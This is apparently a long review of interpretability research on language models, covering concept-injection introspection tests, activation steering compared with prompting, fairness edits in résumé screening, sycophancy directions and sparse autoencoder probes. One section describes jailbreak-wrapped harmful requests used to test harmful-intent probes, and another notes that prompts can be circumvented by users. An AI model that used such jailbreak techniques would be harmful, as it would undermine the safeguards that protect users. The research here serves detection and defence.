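A bias could still be specific to questions about strange experiments, which would fit Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that biases rarely transfer between prompts. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked questions worded almost identically to the detection prompt. In one, the model read a transcript of another model's conversation and judged whether a researcher had injected a thought into the other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way, but at many layers the injected model said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of detection.

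Lederman and Mahowald then focused on the layers where answers about the other model were mostly "no". Under a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen still answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked if it felt that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of injected thoughts were more frequent than either, so they conclude that detection at these layers is real. The difference supports their conclusion, but they measured it in answer rates, and before injection Qwen may be further from "yes" on questions about hands or cows than on a question about injected thoughts. Comparing D before and after injection on these closely matched prompts would be more convincing than the comparison on factual questions.

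On their account, the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept was injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words for some layers. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection rates changed little, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. Naming the concept therefore seems to depend on continued injection, as Morris and Plunkett suspected, so it only weakly supports the claim that the models detect the injection.

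Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, they found that models which reproduce the detection result cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input text. This fits a general anomaly detector better than one that specifically monitors internal states. However, changing the text also changes the activations, so a model that monitors its internal states might detect the change but misidentify its source.

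*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts and concludes that no single linear confound explains the effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a further result from this work, in which removing directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The removal may have made the model more willing to say "yes" in general, without making it better at distinguishing injected trials from the others. Detection rose by about 2.7 logits, and the same shift would raise a false-positive rate of 0.5% to 7.3%. A test with 100 control trials could easily miss a rate of 0.5%. The original detection rate of 10.8% with few or no false positives would still need an explanation.

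### One correlation with two interpretations

Hahami, Sinha and Jain's paper on fine-tuning also reports the correlation of 0.999, but this is probably not a replication. The paper uses the same model, eight layers and five strengths as *Detecting the Disturbance*. Its average difference between the two questions is −0.006 logits with a spread of 0.033, which round to the −0.01 and 0.03 reported there.

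The main text again concludes that a general shift accounts for all of the apparent detection. An appendix contradicts this, treating −0.006 as the shift on the control questions alone and concluding that the model is genuinely sensitive to injections. The reported results support the main text. The paper defines −0.006 as the net signal left after subtracting one shift from the other, and it reports that all the points lie on the diagonal, where the detection and control shifts are equal. If the control questions had barely shifted while the detection question shifted by as much as 3 logits, the points would lie along a flat line.

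Training can give a model an ability it did not show before. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on examples of injections. The model had succeeded in 1 of 240 trials before training. Afterwards it reached 85% accuracy on concepts outside the training set, with no false positives in 60 control trials. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the original model used it.

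Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained models to output the number of the injected sentence. The average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing gives 10%. On comparing injection strengths, a task without any training examples, its average score rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. They report this as transfer, but the rise in the average is mostly a recovery from a score well below chance. Some transfer may be real, because the trained model reached 100% in its best setting. Every pair was also tested with the strengths swapped, so a model that ignored the injections would have scored 50%. The untrained model's answers must therefore have depended on the injections, with a tendency to choose the sentence with the weaker one.

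## Can a prompt do what editing activations does?

Researchers also add vectors to a model's activations to control what it writes. A vector may make replies more polite, for instance, but a user may get the same result by writing "please be polite", which requires no access to the activations. A vector that takes less compute to find might also work as well. Steering results therefore need to be compared with both alternatives.

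### The difference between two averages

The cheapest common steering vector is the difference between two average activations, which Cencerrado and colleagues used to predict correct answers. Here it compares texts that contain a concept with texts that do not. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the two sets of activations at one layer, the vector is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

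To steer with w, a researcher scales it to length 1, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds the result to the activation at every token.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (4, 5) for texts about baseball and (1, 1) for other texts. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). With α = 10, we add 10 times this vector to the activation (2, 1) and get (8, 9). A small α may have no visible effect, while a large one makes the output nonsensical or unrelated to the user's request, so researchers try several values.

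### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from 2024. The model must answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark covers two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents.

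For each concept, a larger language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses. The trained methods learned from these examples, while the sparse autoencoders came already trained and labelled. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the user's request.

Another language model then judged each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

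$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant response that only partly includes the concept (c = 1, r = f = 2) scores 1.5. One that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the request scores 0. For each steering method and concept, the team chose the strength on five requests and tested it on five others.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the sparse autoencoder (%) |
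|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to the weights) | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 43.0 |

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the larger one. The difference of averages beat the sparse autoencoder, but both scored low. An average of 0.24 could come from 16 responses in 100 scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0.

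The gap between prompting and steering depends partly on what counts as steering. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, although it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Edits to activations can therefore perform fairly close to a prompt if they are trained for the task.

The linear probe steered poorly for a different reason. It was one of the best methods for detecting the concepts, with an AUROC of 0.940, yet its direction steered worse than the autoencoder's. A direction that detects a concept well may not be good for steering toward it. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds a concept's signal plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The concept changes only the first entry, so the difference between the average activations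 with and without the concept is close to (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

The benchmark favours prompts over sparse autoencoders for two reasons. First, instruction tuning trains models to follow prompts, including prompts to mention a topic. Second, the concepts come from automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe single words and miss more abstract patterns. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with the latent produces the wrong topic and scores 0. Prompts and differences of averages are built from the label itself, so the same error doesn't lower their scores.

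### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether the labels were the problem. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given them, such as "baseball". A latent predicted a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They dropped rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They then used each latent to steer towards its tag and scored the responses as AxBench does.

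On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA reached roughly 0.6 on this model. Prompts also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, and they still outscored the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that their method is "still not fully competitive with prompting", although according to the paper's full title, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

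The tie with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench and LoRA was not retrained on the new tags. If the tags made the task easier for prompts, they might have made it easier for LoRA too. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it, whereas this procedure keeps only the latents that have a good matching tag. The results therefore show that some latents are effective for steering, but not that a user could find one for any concept.

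Choosing better latents also accounts for part of the improvement, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels.

### Training a vector to compete with a prompt

Other researchers kept the simple form of a steering vector and changed how they trained it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which learns from pairs of responses to the same request x. One response, y_c, contains the concept and the other, y, does not. With the vector added, training increases

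$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log p(y_c \mid x, \text{steered}) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x, \text{steered})$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the concept response improbable. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺). If β is 1 and the average log-probability per token is −1.2 for the concept response and −0.8 for the ordinary one, Δ⁺ is −0.4 and the loss is 0.91. If training changes these to −0.7 and −1.1, the loss falls to 0.51. A second term trains the reverse: after an edit that removes the vector's direction from the activations, the ordinary response should be more probable.

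On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat earlier training objectives and narrowed the gap with prompting, but prompting still did better. RePS had a clearer advantage over prompting at suppressing a concept. Users could get around a prompt that forbade a topic by adding their own text, but the edit withstood the same attacks. Tests that use only ordinary requests would not show this advantage.

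Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how a successful prompt changes the activations. They had a model write a response under a steering prompt, then ran the same response through the model without that prompt. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect there. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) strongly affected some tokens and hardly affected others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added with equal strength at every token.

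Their replacement calculates the strength at each token from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\; u \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here z is the steering vector, and u and b are learned. One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and those under the prompt. Another makes the prompted response more probable. The training can also leave out responses in which the prompt failed, so the edit could in principle outperform the prompt it imitates. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method beats existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compares favourably with prompting on two of them, including AxBench.

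### What the extra control costs

AxBench's score covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The table shows some of the results for the 2B model, with all changes on the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

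| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| Difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

The method that imitates prompts got more of the concept into the text than the prompt did, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without larger side effects, averaged over 11 measures. The prompt also did not beat every method on both concept strength and side effects. Someone who wants the concept in every sentence and cares little about the rest could reasonably choose to edit activations, and can also adjust the strength of the edit.

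Steering also transferred less well to other languages than prompting did in this study. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave the 2B model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the prompt kept all of its improvement in the overall score. The imitation kept 92%, RePS 57% and the difference of averages 46%. The concept usually still appeared, but the responses became less relevant and often less fluent.

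### Instructions to be fair in hiring

A prompt can easily add a topic, because the model only has to do something it can already do on request. It is harder for a prompt to stop a candidate's race from affecting the model's decision, because the model would have to avoid an influence that may appear nowhere in its written reasoning.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical résumés. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages over the four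 instructions.

In a simple version of the task, the instructions appeared to work, and racial bias was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a bias of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. This bias disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Any bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. None of the models' written justifications mentioned race or gender.

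The internal edit begins with a difference of averages for race and another for gender, computed from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. The researchers divide each entry by its standard deviation and scale the result to a direction u of length 1. They then find the point b halfway between the two groups' average positions along u, and move every activation v to that point:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

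If the averages along the race direction are 8 and 4, b is 6, and an activation at 7.5 moves to 6. The edit applies to both directions, at every token and layer. It gives all candidates the same position along u, unlike steering towards one group.

With the edit, bias was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It requires access to the activations, so the researchers could not apply it to the commercial models.

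These results are good evidence that the edit had an effect beyond that of the four instructions, which stayed in the prompt throughout. They are weaker evidence about prompting in general. The main results do not include a run without any anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell whether the instructions reduced the bias, had no effect or contributed to it. There is also no comparison with an edit along random directions.

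Deleting names from résumés is a simpler remedy for name-based bias than editing activations. Karvonen and Marks therefore also tested anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to suggest a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a White one. The open models again favoured the Black-associated résumés, and the edit removed most of the difference. Deleting names would not have helped, because these résumés had none. The result also makes it less likely that the edit only stops the model from recognising particular names.

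### How a fairness score can improve for the wrong reason

A model that rejects every candidate has no measurable hiring bias. In the hiring study, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so the researchers had to use an older model instead. The internal edit probably did not reduce bias by making the model reject everyone, since it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias.

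Fairness prompts have produced a similar illusion on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one kind of question, a context might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them forgot an appointment, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "Unknown". In the other kind, the context makes the answer clear. The bias score for clear contexts is

$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than "Unknown"}} - 1$$

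Suppose a model names a person in 80 of 100 clear questions, and 44 of those answers fit the stereotype, giving it a score of 0.10. If a warning about bias makes it answer "Unknown" 90 times and split the other ten answers evenly between fitting the stereotype and going against it, it gets a perfect score of 0 even though it failed to answer 90 questions.

In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Zhan and colleagues found this pattern in three models from 2022 and 2023. The table compares each model's ordinary answers with its answers under one debiasing prompt, either a short added phrase or a request to reason about bias step by step.

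| Model and prompt | Correct, unclear context (%) | Correct, clear context (%) | "Unknown", clear context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 44.9 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, step by step | 62.0 | 32.7 | 43.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 |

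The phrase made Mistral look much fairer in unclear contexts, and its bias score improved in clear ones too. But it answered "Unknown" to most of the questions it had previously got right. This is a response bias like the preference for "yes" in the introspection experiments, but here the prompt created it. Another prompt, which asked Llama 2 to reconsider its answer, had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 55.1% in clear contexts and lowering it to 34.5% in unclear ones. Both results are consistent with the prompts changing how readily the models answer "Unknown" without improving how well they distinguish the two kinds of context.

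The models are old, and newer ones may handle such prompts better. But the flaw in the score does not depend on the model, and it could just as easily make an internal edit look better than it is.

### Steering against misleading hints

Sycophancy is a cleaner test because the questions have known answers. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a user's remark that "C" is the answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply by the model.

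They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. With the cue added, some answers flipped to the option it suggested, and others stayed correct. The difference between the average activations for flipped and unflipped answers gives a direction for each kind of cue. They tested each direction by computing it on some datasets and subtracting it from the last token's activations on questions from another. They chose the strength that corrected the most flipped answers while leaving at least 90% of the unflipped answers correct.

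The random-direction column below is derived from the reported ratios. The last column is the share of answers that a cue must flip before the edit corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

| Model | Flipped answers corrected (%) | Random direction (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | Flip rate needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1 | 4.7 | 94.8 | 21 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7 | 1.6 | 92.8 | 31 |
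| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6 | 1.1 | 97.7 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2 | 1.5 | 90.4 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 0.2 | 96.4 | 33 |

If a cue flips 300 of Mistral's 1,000 answers, the edit corrects about 40 of those 300 but makes about 67 of the other 700 wrong. The edit also does some damage on questions without cues, where the models kept 94% to 98% of their correct answers, compared with 99% under a random edit of the same strength.

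The comparison with a random direction rules out a general disturbance but does not show that each direction is specific to its cue. Comparing it with the direction for a different cue is a stricter test. When stronger edits were allowed, the matching direction corrected 29.2% of Llama's flipped answers, directions for other cues corrected 21.9%, and a random one corrected 0.8%. About three quarters of the effect therefore did not require the matching direction. For Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%.

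Gupta and colleagues did not include an instruction such as "ignore any hints about the answer" in their main comparison. Their study is therefore evidence that the directions affect the models' answers, but it doesn't show whether steering is more useful than giving the model such an instruction.

### What a tie with a prompt leaves open

If that instruction corrected as many answers as the edit, there would be little practical reason to edit the activations. The direction could still be involved in following hints, however. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so it can affect the answer only by changing activations, and it may, among other changes, shift them along the same direction.

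A researcher could adapt Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction method to check whether the instruction works through the direction. They would run the same question with and without the instruction and measure how far the activations move along the direction. Then they would keep the instruction in the prompt but reset the activations to their original position along that direction. Suppose the instruction normally corrects 20% of flipped answers, but only 3% after this reset and 19% after a reset along a random direction. Most of the instruction's effect then depends on the direction. If the instruction still corrects 20% after the first reset, it can work without moving the activations along the direction, although the direction may still influence answers when there is no instruction.

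An edit that works better than a prompt doesn't show what the edited direction represents, either. In the hiring study, the edit's success suggests that the models' decisions depended on something along the race direction. But Karvonen and Marks note that a college can also signal prestige or region, and names can suggest social class as well as race.

The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products, but they see it as a way to check whether a latent's label describes its effect. To test a "baseball" label, one would compare that latent with others of similar strength and see whether only that one makes the model write about baseball. A prompt that produces better writing about baseball doesn't show whether the label is right.

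## Do sparse autoencoders find what a plain probe misses?

Checking one latent's label doesn't test the larger claim that sparse autoencoders' latents correspond to the concepts a model uses. If they do, a classifier built from a few well-chosen latents should generalize better to new data than a plain probe, which can use any cue in the activation. Teams that tested this in 2025 and 2026 mostly got disappointing results.

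### How an autoencoder gets its latents and labels

Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than an activation has entries, that each concept has its own direction, and that only a few concepts are present at any one token. The autoencoder computes a value z for every latent and then rebuilds the activation x from the latents' directions d:

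$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function f sets most of the values to zero and leaves none negative. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ is the price of using latents. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with values of 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. One latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do so with a value of 5, for a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favours directions that often account for much of an activation on their own. Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest values, BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch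 of activations, and JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

The autoencoder's training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers have to label the latents after training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. A language model receives up to 15 texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model receives the description and 100 test texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

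### Building a probe from a few latents

A sparse probe begins with labelled examples, like any other probe. For each latent i, the researcher takes its average value on the positive examples, Pᵢ, and on the negative examples, Nᵢ, and calculates how far apart they are:

$$\Delta_i = \lvert P_i - N_i \rvert$$

The k latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples become the inputs to a logistic regression. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (October 2026) still selects latents this way. The rule doesn't account for how much a latent varies. A latent that averages 30 on positive examples and 25 on negative ones, with a wide spread in both, would rank above one that is always 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones.

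Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* why they expected probes on sparse autoencoder latents to generalise well. More training data stops a probe from fitting chance patterns, but not from using cues that hold only in one dataset. The team assumed that a concept like harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each of these had its own latents. They therefore expected a probe restricted to those latents to pick up few misleading cues.

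However, the latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information. A sparse probe can therefore outperform a plain probe only if leaving out bad cues improves its performance by more than the lost information reduces it.

### A quiver of arrows

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, covering questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used last-token activations from Gemma 2 9B for the main experiments and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

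Five baseline methods worked directly on the activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multi-layer perceptron

Each baseline used whichever of ten settings performed best on validation data. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents from autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

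The team first set the sparse probes aside, picked the remaining method with the best AUROC on validation data, and recorded its test score. They then added the sparse probes to the candidates, picked again in the same way, and compared the two test scores. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of reporting whichever method has the highest test score, which inflates the benefit of adding methods. If two methods are equally good and each one's test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, reporting the higher score instead of the first method's score adds about 0.011 on average. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say that they made this mistake. On very noisy datasets, sparse probes seemed to win until the team used validation data to choose the method.

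| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes) | Quiver | Slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One sparse probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
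| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test examples | One sparse probe against logistic regression | Lower average score |

The last two conditions did not use a quiver because validation data with wrong labels, or from a different distribution, would be a poor guide to test performance. The practitioner chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets in the standard condition and for as many as 40 in the harder conditions, so the sparse probes often looked best on validation data but then did not improve test results.

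The quiver selects one method, so it cannot detect information that would help only when methods are combined. A sparse probe could make different mistakes from logistic regression but never be selected because it always scores lower. The conditional comparisons used for output probabilities would show what the sparse probe adds in that case.

The team used layer 20 for all 113 tasks because the baselines did best there. This may have put autoencoders at a disadvantage on individual datasets, since they might isolate some concepts better at other layers, and grammar and factual knowledge need not be clearest at the same depth. But the baselines were also limited to layer 20, and many of them would presumably have improved too if the layer could vary by task.

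### Why the probes failed on shifted inputs

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The training texts were in English and the test texts in French. A single latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so its label was broader than what it detected.

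Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUROC from familiar to shifted inputs. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a dataset about whether a text answers a question. (For a third dataset, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which would make sense only if the score had fallen.) These gains were much smaller than the drop, so irrelevant latents explained only a small part of it, and the relevant latents themselves did not transfer.

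### More tokens for both sides

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that probes on sparse autoencoder latents had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. These probes used each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a prompt. The baseline probe used the highest value of each entry in the activation vector, which works poorly because a single entry rarely corresponds to a concept.

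Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to look at. With h_t as the activation at token t and two learned vectors q and v, its score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

Tokens with a high q·h get most of the weight, and v is used to classify. Sparse probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest values over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper says there were 60. The apparent advantage and its later shrinkage therefore both depend on a few datasets.

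Other studies from 2025 found that latents classify well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies use different latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. One of the positive studies compared latents from several tokens only with baselines that used the last token, the same weakness as in the comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues overturned.

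### Bad labels and full stops

Labelled latents could be useful even if they don't improve accuracy, because a person can read the labels to see what a sparse probe relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples that looked impressive at first.

The first came from CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled grammatical or not. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did seem ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. But ordinary logistic regression on the activations also flagged sentences that were wrongly labelled grammatical.

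The latent was still more accurate than a probe with 128 latents on the examples that the three models considered mislabelled, and that probe was much more accurate than logistic regression. But all three classifiers had about the same overall accuracy, so the ones that did better on these examples did worse on the rest. For example, a classifier that is right on half of the mislabelled quarter must be wrong on about a sixth of the rest to match the overall accuracy of the original labels. A single latent cannot fit the labels closely, so it reproduces fewer of their errors but also fewer of their correct answers.

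The second example was a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last characters and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could have learned this from a plain probe too, because their logistic regression gave its highest scores to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

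According to Kantamneni and Engels, the latents were still considerably easier to work with, because public websites already list labels and example texts for them. They also expect the plain probe to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important, since the probe combines cues into one score. But the labels can mislead. In a dataset about places in Italy, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.989 and was clearly active on Italian topics, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

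### The DeepMind test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful user requests because people outside interpretability care about it. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from a different distribution. The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

To make the task difficult, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply, such as an instruction to play a character. The team also turned harmful requests into harmless ones by asking, for example, how many words the request contains, so harmful wording appears under both labels. The shifted set used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

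| Classifier | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Single latent | Failed to fit even the training set | Below the plain probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the plain probe |

The sparse probes fell furthest behind where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. However, the test could not have shown that sparse probes were better, because an AUROC of 0.999 leaves no room for improvement.

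In a second comparison, the team trained a linear probe on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder, with no limit on the number of latents. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data, where the probe ranked about 1 in 20 pairs wrongly instead of 1 in 1,000. Part of the loss on new kinds of request therefore came from information the autoencoder had discarded, which a better way of selecting latents would not have recovered.

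Smith and colleagues found the latents useful for cleaning their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless examples, because only the harmless source contained questions. They removed such differences before training the probes. This also helped the plain probe, so its final score partly depends on the autoencoder.

In the same post, from March 2025, the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Besides the probing result, it cited negative results from others, including AxBench's on steering, and known defects in the latents. The team turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models trained to deceive. It planned to keep using autoencoders, which it expected to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

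### A small gain from better coding

If autoencoders lose information, it may be partly because the encoder has to calculate every latent's value in a single step. Sparse coding is slower because it starts from a set of directions and searches, separately for each activation, for the few values that best reconstruct that activation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) applied a method of this kind, DL-FISTA, to the probing task of Kantamneni and colleagues. DL-FISTA scored 92.38, while latents from an ordinary autoencoder and raw activations both scored 92.21. On Gemma 2 2B, DL-FISTA beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six of the eight, by an average of 0.2 points.

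This is a very small positive result for sparse representations. The lead of 0.17 is about the size of the reported uncertainty, and all the test data resembled the training data. Autoencoder latents never did better than raw activations. The advantage over the autoencoder is more convincing and suggests that the single-step encoder accounts for some of the earlier failures.

### Does sparse probing test the right thing?

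Sam Marks, a co-author of the study on hiring bias, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiments test whether a classifier does better when it relies on a small set of sensible concepts. If a label depended equally on 100 independent concepts, for example, the best 20 would account for only a fifth of the variation in the underlying score, however accurate the latents were.

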